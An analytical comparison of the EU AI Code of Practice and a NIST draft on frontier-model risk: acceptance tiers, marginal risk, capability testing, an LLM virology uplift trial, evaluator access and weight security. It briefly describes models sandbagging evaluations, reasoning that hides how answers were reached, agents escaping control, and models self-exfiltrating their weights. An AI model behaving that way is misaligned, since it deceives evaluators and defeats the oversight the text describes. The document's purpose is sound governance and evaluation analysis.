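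Under Measure 4.2, signatories will proceed with developing, selling or using a model only if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), a table comparing the code with company frameworks, summarises this as a "go/no-go" decision, but the rule also allows for outcomes between the two. If the risks are unacceptable, or will foreseeably become so soon, the signatory must reduce them before proceeding. It might restrict the model's use, hold it back or withdraw it from the market. It then adds protections and repeats the assessment from the start.

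Benefits have a less obvious place in the EU method. The measures on acceptance don't mention them, though a recital encourages protections that reduce biological risks without unduly harming biomedical uses. Another recital refers to the precautionary principle, the idea that a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to ignore a serious danger. Under the NIST draft, a company can raise its risk tolerance to account for a model's benefits. A signatory to the EU code could perhaps argue that benefits make a certain risk acceptable, but it would have to do so in a justification whose stated purpose is to show that the risk itself is acceptable.

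### How much freedom the developer keeps

Both documents let the developer set the threshold, so a company might choose one that suits its release schedule. The NIST draft relies on record-keeping to guard against this. A developer following the draft records the criteria it used to match protections to capabilities, and its basis for concluding that the release was within its risk tolerance. It also plans in advance how it will respond if later tests show that the protections are too weak. NIST encourages it to publish relevant details of how it made the decision. A company with an extremely high tolerance could do all of this. Outsiders might then object to the tolerance, but the draft doesn't specify how much is too much.

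The EU code doesn't define "acceptable" either, and a signatory could set a tier so high that no model would reach it for years. However, the company has to put its criteria in a written framework, which it must finalise within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model and at least two weeks before that model goes on the market. The AI Office then receives an unredacted copy. If the company later changes a tier, it must record how and why in a changelog. It could still raise a tier that its new model was about to reach, but it would have to explain the change to the AI Office.

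The method requires that there always be a tier the model hasn't reached, so a company whose model reaches the top tier has to write another above it. This is harmless if the company keeps the old tier and its protections, but becomes a problem if the company treats the new tier as the only one that matters.

The code also requires the tiers to be "appropriate", which Samwald and colleagues define partly by reference to best practice, meaning the methods that providers of these models accept as best. This is circular, because if the few providers all set lenient tiers, those tiers could start to look like best practice. But the framework as a whole must meet a higher standard, the state of the art, which includes research and governance beyond current best practice. This gives the AI Office a basis for criticising practices shared by the whole industry, at least where outside researchers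 have shown that something better is possible.

Companies may differ less if they interpret the code in the same way. According to the European Commission, signatories have established a Signatory Taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help them apply the code coherently. METR (2025) published an example framework that companies can copy and adapt, with separate parts on accepting risks and on estimating when models will reach higher tiers. METR warned that the document doesn't necessarily represent its view of an ideal framework. If companies used a common layout, readers could compare their tiers side by side and spot lenient ones more easily.

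A signatory can use a risk tier without the AI Office's prior approval, but the Office reads the justification for it. If the Office finds the justification poor, the company may have trouble showing that it has met the legal duties behind the code. An American developer that chose a high risk tolerance under the NIST draft would face no equivalent difficulty.

### A worked example of accumulating risk

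The two methods can disagree, as in this invented example. Suppose that existing tools give an attacker a 1.0% chance of carrying out a certain attack. A company then releases five models in turn, and each adds 0.2 percentage points to that chance. The company has set a fixed tier at 1.5%.

| | Attacker's chance of success | Added since the previous step | Added to the original tools | At or above the 1.5% tier? |
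|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original tools | 1.0% | – | – | No |
| Model 1 | 1.2% | 0.2 points | 0.2 points | No |
| Model 2 | 1.4% | 0.2 points | 0.4 points | No |
| Model 3 | 1.6% | 0.2 points | 0.6 points | Yes |
| Model 4 | 1.8% | 0.2 points | 0.8 points | Yes |
| Model 5 | 2.0% | 0.2 points | 1.0 point | Yes |

Over the five models, the chance of success doubles, so the expected number of successes in 500 attempts rises from five to ten. But if the company compares each model only with the one before it, every release looks much like the last. The proportional increases even shrink, from a fifth with the first model to a ninth with the fifth.

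The third model reaches the fixed tier. With a safety margin, the company could act one release sooner, because if it thought its estimates might be 0.2 points too low, it would treat the second model's 1.4% as a possible 1.6%.

The example simplifies the EU code, which requires tiers to be based on capabilities. A signatory therefore can't define a tier by an attacker's chance of success alone. It would have to find a level of test performance that roughly corresponds to a 1.5% chance of success in a real attack, and it might get that level wrong.

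Supporters of marginal risk reply, with good reason, that withholding a model prevents no harm if releasing it would add no risk. Suppose a rival's model already gives attackers a 2.0% chance of success, and the rival does not intend to withdraw it. If the company withholds an equally dangerous model, the chance stays at 2.0%, and the public loses any benefits the model would have brought. Some developers include a version of this reasoning in their frameworks, in clauses about what competitors release.

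The reply is correct if the alternative is as useful to the attacker. But the rival's model might be expensive, hard to use or closely monitored, and a second model without those drawbacks would add risk even if both scored the same in tests. NIST accounts for this by advising developers to consider whether a model would lower the cost of malicious activity or increase its scale or frequency.

The reply is also much weaker when the company created the baseline itself. In the example, all five models come from one company. If they run on its own servers, it could withdraw or restrict the earlier ones, so it can't treat their effect as fixed. The problem is harder with several companies, because each may correctly conclude that its own release makes little difference given what the others have done, while the chance of a successful attack rises for everyone.

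A developer could deal with this by measuring the increase in risk in two ways. Comparing the model with the best tool now available shows what withholding the model would achieve, while comparing it with the level of risk on a fixed date shows how far the danger has grown. The NIST draft permits both comparisons, but a developer that made only the first would still be following it.

The EU code has the opposite weakness. A signatory whose model crosses a tier may have to apply strong protections even though attackers can freely use an equally capable model without any, so the effort might protect nobody. The burden is limited because the tier calls for protections and doesn't ban the model. The signatory could also revise the tier and explain that the rest of the market had changed.

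### Why the two tests suit different harms

Marginal risk is most useful for judging misuse because attackers choose between tools, so the danger depends largely on the best one available to them. Someone who already has a good guide to breaking into a network gains little from another guide of the same quality.

With accidents, however, a second risky model adds to the risk from the first instead of replacing it. If two companies each run an agent that might escape their control, there are two ways for something to go wrong. Similarly, a second biased hiring tool used by other employers harms other applicants. A company could not excuse such a model by pointing out that a rival's is just as bad.

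The NIST draft covers only deliberate misuse, so its test of how much risk a model adds mostly fits its subject. The EU code also covers loss of control and other unintended harms, for which a fixed level of risk makes more sense. But the code still uses comparison in places. Its descriptions of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk and of cyber offence refer to "significantly lowering the barriers to entry" for malicious actors, and a signatory can't tell whether a model has lowered a barrier without knowing how high it was before. The code also lists studies of other models on the market as a way to gather information about a risk. It has no general rule, however, that only the added risk counts.

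In its comments on the second NIST draft, CDT welcomes the fuller guidance on weighing a model's possible benefits against its risks when deciding whether to release it, but takes no position on a related change, the draft's greater emphasis on marginal risk.

CDT also wanted developers to consult independent experts throughout the process, because employees have a stronger interest in the outcome. That interest could easily bias the baseline, so consulting outside experts would still improve an assessment of marginal risk. A developer that overestimates what attackers can already do will underestimate what its model adds, and the model's test results won't reveal the mistake. An outside specialist in biological weapons or computer crime would be more likely to notice it.

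### "Similarly safe or safer" models

Under Appendix 2 of the EU code, a signatory may treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" if it compares well with a safe reference model. The status applies to one risk at a time, so a model could have it for biological weapons but not for cyber offence.

The reference model must either have gone on the market before the code's publication in July 2025 or have completed the full assessment with an acceptable result and a Model Report sent to the AI Office. The signatory must also have enough information about the model's design, abilities and protections, and there must be no other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.

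The signatory then compares the newer model with the reference model. The signatory must not foresee any materially different way for the harm to happen with the newer model. The newer model's scores on relevant light-weight benchmarks (quick, standard tests) must all be equal to or lower than the reference model's, within a negligible margin of error. There must also be no known difference between the models that would foreseeably and materially increase the risk. Uncertainty about any of these conditions calls for a wide safety margin.

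The status means that the signatory doesn't need independent outside evaluators to test the model for that risk before release, or to give them free access afterwards. The signatory may also avoid publishing a summary of the Model Report. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, calls this "a pretty broad ranging clause". The talk gives the example of a company that trains Opus, Sonnet and Haiku together, which are Anthropic's names for its large, medium and small models. If the company can show that Opus is safe and gives Sonnet similar protections, it would make little sense to repeat every expensive test on Sonnet.

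Comparison is fairly safe in that example because it extends a conclusion about the most capable model to weaker ones. NIST has a looser version for developers with limited resources. In its example, laboratory studies have found that model A gives meaningful help with synthesising viruses. A developer might conclude that model B's risk is manageable because B scores much lower on questions about laboratory work. This is weaker evidence than a comparison with a safe model, because it shows only that B is less dangerous than A, unless the developer also knows the score at which a model becomes dangerous.

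The EU comparison is riskier when the newer model is more capable than the reference model. Although the newer model's scores should be no higher than the reference model's, Samwald and colleagues allow signatories to disregard "minor increases in capabilities" that cause no material increase in risk. This allowance is sensible for a single step, but small increases can add up over several. Suppose that, in the invented example, the first model is a safe reference and the company considers an extra 0.2 points immaterial, so the second model counts as similarly safe. If the second model can then become the reference for the third, and the third for the fourth, the company could reach the fifth without ever finding a material increase.

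The code can be read as either allowing or ruling out such a chain. A model released after the code's publication can serve as a reference only if it has completed the full assessment. Signatories must carry out that assessment for every model before it goes on the market, so on one reading the second model qualifies. However, the appendix also refers to parts of the full assessment from which a similarly safe model was exempt. One could argue that a model that skipped those parts never completed the assessment and therefore can't be a reference. This reading would stop the chain at the second model and fits the code's purpose better, but it isn't explicit in the text.

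Even if chains are possible, the tiers still apply. Nothing in Appendix 2 excuses a similarly safe model from the acceptance criteria, so the company would still have to compare its third model with the 1.5% level and would find that the model had crossed it. But the company might know less about the model by then, because quick benchmarks can miss a gradual change and outside evaluators may not have examined any of its models since the first. Small increases can therefore accumulate unnoticed more easily than the tiers alone would suggest, though less easily than under a test of marginal risk alone.

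If the reference model turns out to be unsafe, the appendix gives the signatory six months to find another reference or complete the parts of the assessment it skipped. The newer model may stay on the market in the meantime, as long as the signatory still has reason to consider its risks acceptable. Always comparing new models with the last one that went through the full assessment, including outside evaluation, would prevent most of the drift. In the example, the company would then see that the fifth model is 0.8 points above the first, four times the increase it had been willing to ignore.

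## Testing models for dangerous capabilities

A developer has to find out what its model can do before it can apply either test of acceptable risk. A capability test measures how well the model performs a dangerous task without safeguards. Red-teaming the safeguards measures how hard it is to get the same performance from the version customers will use. A developer needs both results because a very capable model behind strong safeguards may be safer in practice than a weaker model with none.

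### The NIST sequence

NIST advises developers to test a model during training, after training, and again once it is part of a product. They can begin with automated or otherwise cheap tests, such as a set of virology questions that a computer can mark. These tests are meant to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability. If the model fails even easy questions, the developer can reasonably stop there. If it does well, or the result is unclear, the developer moves on to more expensive and precise tests.

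A high score on a cheap test is weak evidence that a model is dangerous, because more realistic tests may not confirm it. Cheap tests therefore serve to screen out models that score low, and they are useful only as long as some models do. NIST observes that the best models often match human experts on chemical and biological tasks that are simpler than the misuse in question, so developers of such models should expect to pay for the more realistic tests as well.

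At each stage the developer should also carry out elicitation, which is technical work to bring out a model's full capabilities. This includes improving the prompts, fine-tuning the model (training it further on relevant examples) and building scaffolding, which is software that lets the model use tools or work through a long task in steps. Without elicitation, a model might fail a test only because it had no way to run code, which an attacker would soon fix. If attackers could put more effort into elicitation than the developer did, NIST advises allowing for the gap when interpreting the results. It also recommends keeping test questions out of the training data and measuring any overlap, since training on the answers inflates a model's score.

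The developer then asks a red team to defeat the safeguards. NIST recommends giving the team a definite goal, a measure of success and an incentive to succeed. The goal may be a harmless substitute for the real crime, but it must be at least as easy to achieve. Otherwise the team's failure might only mean that the substitute was too hard.

The developer compares the red team's expertise, resources and time with those of the relevant attacker. If a criminal gang could spend six months looking for a way around a filter and the red team has only four weeks, the developer could compensate by giving the team deeper access to the model or splitting the task into easier pieces. The team should know at least as much about the system as an attacker would, and the developer should consider waiving terms of service that would prohibit the work. NIST also suggests finding the lowest level of access at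 which the team succeeds, because harm that requires the model's weights is a different problem from harm that requires only an ordinary customer account.

### How NIST classifies tests

Appendix C of the NIST draft sorts tests by five characteristics:

| Characteristic | Main options |
|---|---|
| Environment | Questions and answers, with or without tools; a computer system; conversation with people; physical work; a simulation |
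| Grading | A known correct answer; an expert or AI system with a marking guide; a measurable effect on the environment |
| Role of the model | Works alone, or assists a person (an "uplift study") |
| Conclusion | Absolute performance on a realistic task, or performance relative to another model or to people |
| Relation to misuse | Close match; safe substitute; one step of the misuse; a task needing similar skills; a simpler task |

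How a test task relates to misuse largely determines what a developer can infer from the result. If a model can't do one necessary step of an attack, it probably can't help much with the whole attack. If it can do that step, the developer still knows little about whether it can do the others. Tasks simpler than the actual misuse have the same limitation, so they provide better evidence that a model lacks a dangerous capability than that it has one.

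### Chemical, biological and cyber tests

NIST's Appendix D describes four types of test for chemical and biological misuse. Automated benchmarks put hundreds or thousands of questions to the model. In assistant tasks, testers request usable guidance, such as a complete laboratory protocol, and experts grade the responses. In expert assessments, specialists question the model freely, sometimes posing as malicious users. Uplift studies compare people who have the model with people who don't. NIST considers these studies generally more reliable than expert opinion because they measure what people achieve. The most thorough and expensive kind takes place in a working laboratory.

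NIST gives fairly detailed advice on designing uplift studies. The sample should be large enough to rule out a worrying effect. Participants should have about as much expertise as the attackers in the threat profile, and time to get used to the model. Researchers should allow several attempts at each task, because people often improve after a first failure, and should measure speed and confidence as well as success. They should also look closely at the best performers, since a few people who could do serious harm with the model matter more than a modest average result. When different tests give conflicting results, NIST recommends erring on the side of caution.

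Cyber misuse is easier to test directly, because a model can attack a realistic network in isolation without hurting anyone. Appendix E discusses "capture the flag" exercises, where the model must break into a vulnerable system and find a hidden piece of text. These come with automatic scoring, but those written for competitions are small puzzles with guaranteed solutions. NIST therefore advises using them mainly to compare a model with other models or with human experts. It also recommends a wide range of tasks, since skill at finding memory errors in software may be a poor predictor of skill at finding design flaws in a login system.

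To elicit a model's best performance, developers can try out tools and prompts on practice tasks, then run the best combination on separate test tasks. They should record how much computing power and how many attempts they used, because a model may do much better with more of either. NIST also suggests estimating how much users will improve the model's performance after release, when far more people will be experimenting with it than any test team could employ.

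### What signatories of the EU code commit to

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the EU code's Safety and Security chapter the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects developers to test their models. Under Measure 3.2, signatories evaluate a model's capabilities, propensities, affordances and effects using methods that are at least state of the art. They must include open-ended testing, in which testers look for behaviour that nobody predicted. Samwald and colleagues give examples of methods that are close to NIST's, including question sets, red-teaming and uplift studies.

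Appendix 3 sets the standard for the full assessment before release; the lighter tests during development don't have to meet it. The evaluations must have three qualities:

- **Internal validity:** the result is as accurate as science allows within the test itself. A signatory might show this with a large enough sample, adequate statistical power (the chance of detecting a real effect of a given size) and repeated runs under different conditions.
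- **External validity:** the result is a suitable guide to the model's behaviour outside the test. Evidence for this could include a record of how the test differs from the real world.
- **Reproducibility:** other researchers can obtain consistent results with the same data, code and conditions.

Elicitation must be at least state of the art. Signatories must match the elicitation abilities of the misuse actors in their risk scenarios and test the model with the kinds of tools customers are likely to give it.

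Signatories of the EU code must also minimise the risk that the model deceives its testers, for example by underperforming on purpose ("sandbagging"). NIST makes no specific recommendation on this, probably because it focuses on human attackers, but sandbagging could spoil a misuse test too. A model that performs badly in a test of hacking skills might still perform well for a criminal who has fine-tuned it. Fine-tuning is one of the elicitation methods the EU code lists, and a large improvement after a little of it would suggest that the earlier score was too low. Signatories can also inspect the model's written reasoning and the record of its actions, although reasoning that looks honest may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

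Test teams need technical skill, knowledge of the risk, and enough time, computing power, engineering support and access to the model. Where appropriate, access includes the model's internal activity, its raw outputs and a "helpful-only" version, which has few or no safeguards. The EU code gives at least 20 business days as an example of an appropriate testing period for most risks and methods, including the time to design a test, fix its faults and analyse the results. This is not a fixed minimum, but a company that allowed only three days would have to justify the shorter period.

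### Where the texts agree

Much of the technical content in Appendix 3 of the EU Code is similar to the NIST draft. Both texts recommend nearly the same elicitation methods and call for tests that outsiders could repeat. They differ mainly in how much choice the developer has and who sees the evidence.

| Subject | NIST draft | EU code |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation | Maximise performance through prompts, scaffolding, fine-tuning or other means | Use at least state-of-the-art methods, such as prompts, scaffolding, tools and fine-tuning |
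| Attackers' skill | Account for any gap between evaluators and attackers | Match the elicitation abilities of relevant misuse actors |
| Repeatability | Describe each test in enough detail to reproduce it | Ensure that evaluations are reproducible |
| Safeguards | Check whether an adequately resourced red team can defeat them | Test them under attack, in proportion to how far the acceptance decision relies on them |
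| Deliberate underperformance | No specific recommendation | Minimise the risk |
| Outside evaluators | Consider independence when choosing a red team | Use them for each systemic risk unless an exception applies |

The EU code turns NIST's suggestion about attackers' skill into a commitment. A developer following NIST may run a weaker test and correct for the weakness when it interprets the score, but a signatory to the code has to run the stronger test. This is an improvement because nobody knows how large the correction should be. A developer that has never tried fine-tuning its model for cyberattacks, for example, has little basis for guessing how much fine-tuning would help a criminal.

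Signatories must also give the AI Office a Model Report that includes all results relevant to understanding the risks, an explanation of how they elicited and scored the model, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The AI Office can ask for more. Random samples help a reader spot a model that failed for a trivial reason, such as a broken tool. NIST suggests keeping similar records, including a representative part of the test data, but lets the developer decide who receives them.

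### A laboratory trial with novices

A randomised trial run in summer 2025 illustrates how hard these standards are to meet. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) tested whether large language models (LLMs) help beginners with practical work in virology. Of the 153 participants, all with little laboratory experience, 77 could use LLMs and the internet, and 76 could use only the internet. The LLM group had access to the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests.

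The participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory. Staff gave them goals and safety training but no protocols, and the participants had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The five tasks together modelled building a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus that scientists use to carry genes into cells. The main endpoint was completing three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had submitted them.

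Four of the 77 LLM users (5.2%) completed all three tasks, compared with five of the 76 internet users (6.6%). The risk ratio (the first rate divided by the second) was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with LLMs cutting the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it.

Other results were more favourable to the LLMs. The success rate for growing cells was 68.8% with LLMs and 55.3% without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. LLM users also succeeded about six days sooner on average. Hong and colleagues divided the four main tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the LLM group reached the step.

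After the trial, the researchers combined the evidence from all five tasks in a Bayesian model, which gives probabilities for different sizes of effect. They estimated that LLMs would multiply the chance of success at a typical task of this kind by about 1.4 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability of any benefit. For the three central tasks together, they estimated a ratio of 1.32 (interval 0.69 to 2.35).

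The trial was too small for such difficult tasks. The researchers planned it assuming success rates of 40.4% with LLMs and 18.8% without. Given the 6.6% rate they saw with the internet alone, they calculated that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By the usual formulas, a trial using the same kind of one-sided test would need roughly 250 to 300 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate from 6.6%.

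### What a developer could conclude

In NIST's classification, this is a laboratory uplift study on a safe substitute task. It suits the NIST draft well because the group with only the internet provides the baseline for marginal risk. Applying the Bayesian ratios for the three central tasks to that baseline gives a rough idea of the stakes:

| Case | Successes per 100 novices | Change from internet only |
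|---|---|---|
| Internet only, as observed | 6.6 | – |
| With LLMs, as observed | 5.2 | −1.4 |
| With LLMs, lower limit of the model | 4.5 | −2.0 |
| With LLMs, central estimate | 8.7 | +2.1 |
| With LLMs, upper limit of the model | 15.5 | +8.9 |

These figures are calculated as if the baseline were exact, although it is based on five people. They also apply to a laboratory where someone else had supplied the equipment and materials, so they aren't the chances of making a weapon.

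A developer following NIST could conclude that the mid-2025 models gave novices a modest benefit on most tasks and that a very large benefit was unlikely under these conditions, but not that the models gave no benefit. Whether the trial supports a release depends on the size of effect the developer had decided would be worrying. The statistical model's interval includes a doubling but not a threefold increase. Because the results are mixed, NIST's advice on caution would favour planning for some uplift, with a larger margin of safety because the estimate is so uncertain. The developer could still decide that the possible increase was within its risk tolerance and go ahead with the release.

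Marginal risk also depends on how many people try, and the evidence on this is mixed. LLM users were more likely to start tasks, which suggests that a model might encourage more attempts. But their belief that the models were helping them fell between weeks two and eight, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

A signatory of the EU code would begin by assessing the quality of the evidence. Random assignment, blind assessment and a preregistered plan support the trial's internal validity, while its low statistical power counts against it. External validity is limited because participants did not have to set up a laboratory or join the separate tasks into one project. Hong and colleagues documented these differences from real-world conditions, as the code suggests, but this does not make the results apply more widely.

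Elicitation is a bigger problem. The participants had four hours of training in using LLMs, and 40% of the LLM group never uploaded an image for a model to analyse. That may be realistic for a lone beginner, but it doesn't represent a misuse actor who knows how to get good answers from a model or can connect it to specialised biology software. The researchers warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. A signatory could therefore use the trial as one part of its assessment, but would also need tests in which skilled people tried to get the best performance they could from the model. Heavier LLM use did not predict success at growing cells, so it is unclear how much participants would have gained from more practice.

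Suppose the signatory had set a risk tier at a doubling of novices' success on the three central tasks. The central estimate of 1.32 is below the tier, but the upper limit of 2.35 is above it. The required safety margin has to allow for weak elicitation and other assessment errors, so the signatory would struggle to justify claiming that the model was safely below the tier. It would sensibly apply the protections planned for that tier while gathering better evidence. If the tier were a fivefold increase, the same trial would be much more reassuring, though the signatory would have to explain to the AI Office why a fourfold increase was acceptable.

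Uncertainty therefore counts against release under both texts but does not automatically prevent it. The EU code's compulsory margin suits a result like this one better than NIST's optional margin, because a company under commercial pressure could easily present "no significant difference" as proof that its model is harmless.

The result applies only to the models in the trial. A developer with a newer and more capable model could use those models as a baseline, but would need new tests to show that the benefit to novices was still modest.

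### Time and access for outside evaluators

Under the EU code, both the signatory company's own team and independent external evaluators must test the model for each systemic risk. The external evaluators need expertise in the risk, experience of model evaluations and suitable security. They must not depend on the company financially, operationally or in their management, and must be free from its control when they reach conclusions. The company must give them the same standard of access, information, time and resources as its own team, and may not store or analyse their test inputs and outputs without permission.

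There are two exceptions. One is for "similarly safe or safer" models. The other is for a signatory that has searched early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and still can't find a qualified evaluator. The signatory must then count the missing evaluation as a further source of uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. This allowance is reasonable in a field with few specialists, but a company could abuse it by offering terms that no good evaluator would accept.

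After release, signatories must also give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories promise not to retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and normally can't delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. NIST recommends a similar legal "safe harbor" for researchers who act in good faith, and suggests that developers consider giving vetted researchers a model with fewer safeguards.

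In the 2025 laboratory trial, Hong and colleagues studied models from three competing companies for eight weeks with the safety classifiers off. This is unusually good access for outside researchers, although it may fall short of access to a helpful-only version, since switching off a separate classifier doesn't remove refusals trained into the model itself. METR's investigation of the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face shows that outsiders can also examine the behaviour and reasoning of a company's agents after an incident.

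Neither case shows that evaluators get enough time before a release, when their findings could most easily change the decision to release. The trial used models already available, and participants received GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 only when the companies released them, on days 28 and 35. Its 39 sessions, one per working day, took nearly twice the EU code's 20 business days, not counting recruitment and data analysis. The 20-day period therefore suits computer-based tests much better than laboratory trials. A company that wanted evidence from such a trial before release would have to hold the model back for months or test an earlier version.

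The trial's funding also shows how hard it can be to judge independence. One of its two funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading AI developers. Both funders advised on the design and had a representative on the advisory board, but neither had authority over the study's design or conduct. If a signatory relied on a similar trial, the AI Office would have to decide whether money from such a body amounts to financial dependence. A very strict standard could exclude some of the few groups able to do this work, while a lenient one would let companies choose and pay their own evaluators through an intermediary.

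Signatories must describe in the Model Report what access and resources their outside evaluators received, or arrange for the evaluators to tell the AI Office directly. The second option is better because an evaluator given too little time has more reason than the company to report it.

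## Security, responsibility, reporting and incidents

A company's reasons for releasing a model may no longer hold if a thief copies the weights and runs the model without its safeguards, or if customers use it in a way that no test covered. Both documents therefore add duties that run alongside testing and continue after release. The EU code sets out most of them in Commitments 6 to 10, and the NIST draft includes them under its objectives on protecting the model, responding to misuse and disclosing practices.

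| Subject | NIST draft | EU code | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of theft | Practice 3.1: consider who might want the model and how skilled they are | Measure 6.1: name the attackers that security must stop | No minimum attacker in the NIST draft |
| Securing the model | Practice 3.2: protect it in proportion to the risk | Measure 6.2 and Appendix 4: adopt listed controls or equivalents | No fixed controls in the NIST draft |
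| Monitoring | Practice 6.1: watch each distribution channel, and request that distributors do so too | Measure 3.5: monitor the model after release | No request to distributors in the EU code |
| Response to incidents | Practice 6.2: assign responsibilities, make plans, consider drills | Measures 8.1 and 9.2: assign an owner, report the response | No drills in the EU code |
| Raising concerns | Practice 6.3: protect and reward people who report problems, and rule on concerns promptly | Measures 8.3 and 9.1: promote a healthy risk culture, tell outsiders how to report incidents | No process for ruling on public concerns in the EU code |
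| Outside researchers | Practice 6.4: offer a safe harbour to those acting in good faith | Measure 3.5: don't retaliate against independent external evaluators | Fewer people protected by the EU code |
| Bounties | Practice 6.5: reward people who find model flaws | Measure 3.5 and Appendix 4.5: bounties as a monitoring option and a security control | Bounties for model flaws only an example in the EU code |
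| Public reporting | Practice 7.1: publish regular transparency reports | Measure 10.2: publish summaries where necessary | Publication conditional in the EU code |
| Detailed disclosure | Practice 7.2: share details with other developers and companies in the supply chain | Measures 1.4 and 7.1 to 7.7: give the AI Office the framework and Model Report | No regulator in the NIST draft; no general duty to inform other developers in the EU code |
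| Incident reports | Practice 7.3: share verified reports | Measure 9.3: report by set deadlines | No deadlines in the NIST draft |
| Company roles | No separate practice | Measures 8.1 and 8.2: assign four roles and fund them | Very little in the NIST draft |
| Keeping records | No set period | Measures 9.4 and 10.1: at least five years for incidents, ten for models | No minimum period in the NIST draft |
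| Other companies | Section 3: advice for cloud providers, hosting platforms and others | No separate measure | Only model providers covered by the EU code |

### Protecting the weights

The NIST objective on theft applies only where theft would pose a particular misuse risk, which is why its title includes the words "if necessary". The developer reviews its threat profiles and considers who might want the model, how skilled they are, whether an employee might help them and how well the company follows ordinary cybersecurity guidance. The developer may also hire people to attack its systems.

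If theft of a model would matter, NIST recommends protection "commensurate with risk". The company might limit which employees can reach the weights, or use two-party control so that nobody can open them alone. It should also guard against large transfers of data and against extraction attacks, in which an outsider reconstructs part of a model from its answers to many queries. NIST's definition of unauthorized access also covers code and other information that would substantially help someone recreate the model.

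This draft recommends, more firmly than usual, that a developer relying on confidentiality to manage misuse risk develop the model only if it has sufficiently reduced the risk of theft. If the developer learns that theft has become more likely, it should adjust or halt development until it has the risk under control.

The EU code requires each signatory to set a Security Goal, which names the groups its security must be able to stop. Samwald and colleagues give a minimum for outsiders: about ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. These attackers already have major infrastructure for cyberattacks but no access to the company. If the operation lasted six months, the budget would allow at most about €16,700 per person per month for all expenses. That fits a capable criminal group better than the intelligence service of a large state.

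The goal must also cover insiders and any other attackers the company should expect, given what its models can do now and may do later. The code's definition of insiders includes AI models, because a model might copy its own weights out of storage ("self-exfiltration"). NIST's example of an insider is a person who helps develop or deploy the model.

Appendix 4 of the code then lists controls in five groups:

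- **General security:** multi-factor login, email filtering, rules on portable storage and regular software updates.
- **Stored weights:** a register of every device that holds unreleased weights, alerts when someone copies them to an unmanaged device, strong encryption and restricted access to data centres.
- **Access through software:** a check at least every six months of which people and programs can reach the weights, security reviews of those programs, and limits on how fast data can leave.
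- **Insiders:** background checks, staff training, checks for tampering with training data, and sandboxes, which are isolated environments that restrict what a model can reach.
- **Assurance:** red-team attacks on the company's own systems, bounties for finding security holes, tests of staff integrity, outside reviews where the company lacks expertise, and a team that responds to alerts.

The limit on outgoing data slows the theft of a model's weights, which gives the security team more time to notice it. If the weights fill one terabyte, a thief could copy them in about 28 hours at 10 megabytes per second, but would need about 116 days at 100 kilobytes per second.

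A signatory may replace a listed control with another that achieves the same objective, but must justify the substitution in its Model Report. For example, the code names a chip for storing encryption keys, and a company whose machines lack that chip could use a different secure device. Signatories can also phase in the controls as a model becomes more capable.

Much of the practical advice overlaps, and both texts refer to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND. The EU minimum makes a difference mainly where a company thinks only unskilled people would misuse its model. NIST's biological appendix advises that such a company may not need the highest level of security for its weights. This is sensible if the thief and the misuser are the same person, but a skilled group could steal the weights and post them online, where a novice could download them. The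 EU code requires signatories to be able to stop the skilled group, regardless of who they expect to misuse the model.

The EU code's minimum could still be too low for the most valuable models, since a state could send many more than ten people. NIST's cyber appendix explicitly tells companies to consider attackers up to and including nation states wherever a break-in would defeat their other protections. Under the EU code, a signatory would have to recognise for itself that a state was among its expected attackers.

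Neither text always requires developers to secure weaker models. A developer following NIST's drafts may conclude that protection isn't necessary, and the EU code exempts a model that is less capable than one anyone can already download.

### Who is responsible inside the company

Commitment 8 of the EU code deals with a problem that no test or lock can solve. The people who want to release a model are often the people who know most about it, and they may be the ones deciding whether it is safe. Samwald and colleagues divide responsibility into four roles:

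- **Oversight:** a board committee, or an independent body such as a council, supervises how the company manages systemic risk.
- **Ownership:** the executives who run research or products manage the risks that their work creates, including the response to serious incidents.
- **Support and monitoring:** another executive, such as a chief risk officer, helps with the risk work and checks it. This person can't also be in charge of research or products.
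- **Assurance:** an internal auditor or similar person, with outside help where appropriate, tells the board whether the whole process is adequate.

The code presumes that a company with this arrangement has met the measure, as long as the arrangement suits the company's risks. Companies may organise themselves differently if they still assign all four responsibilities clearly.

Suppose a head of product wants to release a model before a competitor does, but the test team has an unexplained result. The head of product owns the risk and has a strong interest in calling it small. The chief risk officer has no product to launch and can challenge that view, and the auditor can later check whether anyone considered the objection. The code doesn't give the risk officer a veto, so the chief executive could overrule the objection, but the Model Report must describe how the company decided to proceed.

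Boards must also monitor whether the people in these roles get enough staff, money, information and computing power. Computing power matters because safety tests may need the same chips that a company wants for training its next model or serving customers.

The code's measure on risk culture is less strict. Its examples of a healthy culture include anonymous surveys in which staff are comfortable raising concerns, a yearly reminder of the whistleblower policy, and no retaliation against workers who give the authorities information they reasonably believe to be true. These are indicators of good practice, and a company could promote a healthy culture in other ways, but the EU's separate whistleblower law applies regardless.

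The NIST draft says very little about how to divide responsibility. It recommends an organisational plan with resources, timelines and a process for deciding on releases, but doesn't suggest who should decide or who should be independent of whom. Its only explicit advice on assigning responsibility concerns incident response. It refers developers to other guidance, including NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, for help with organisational plans.

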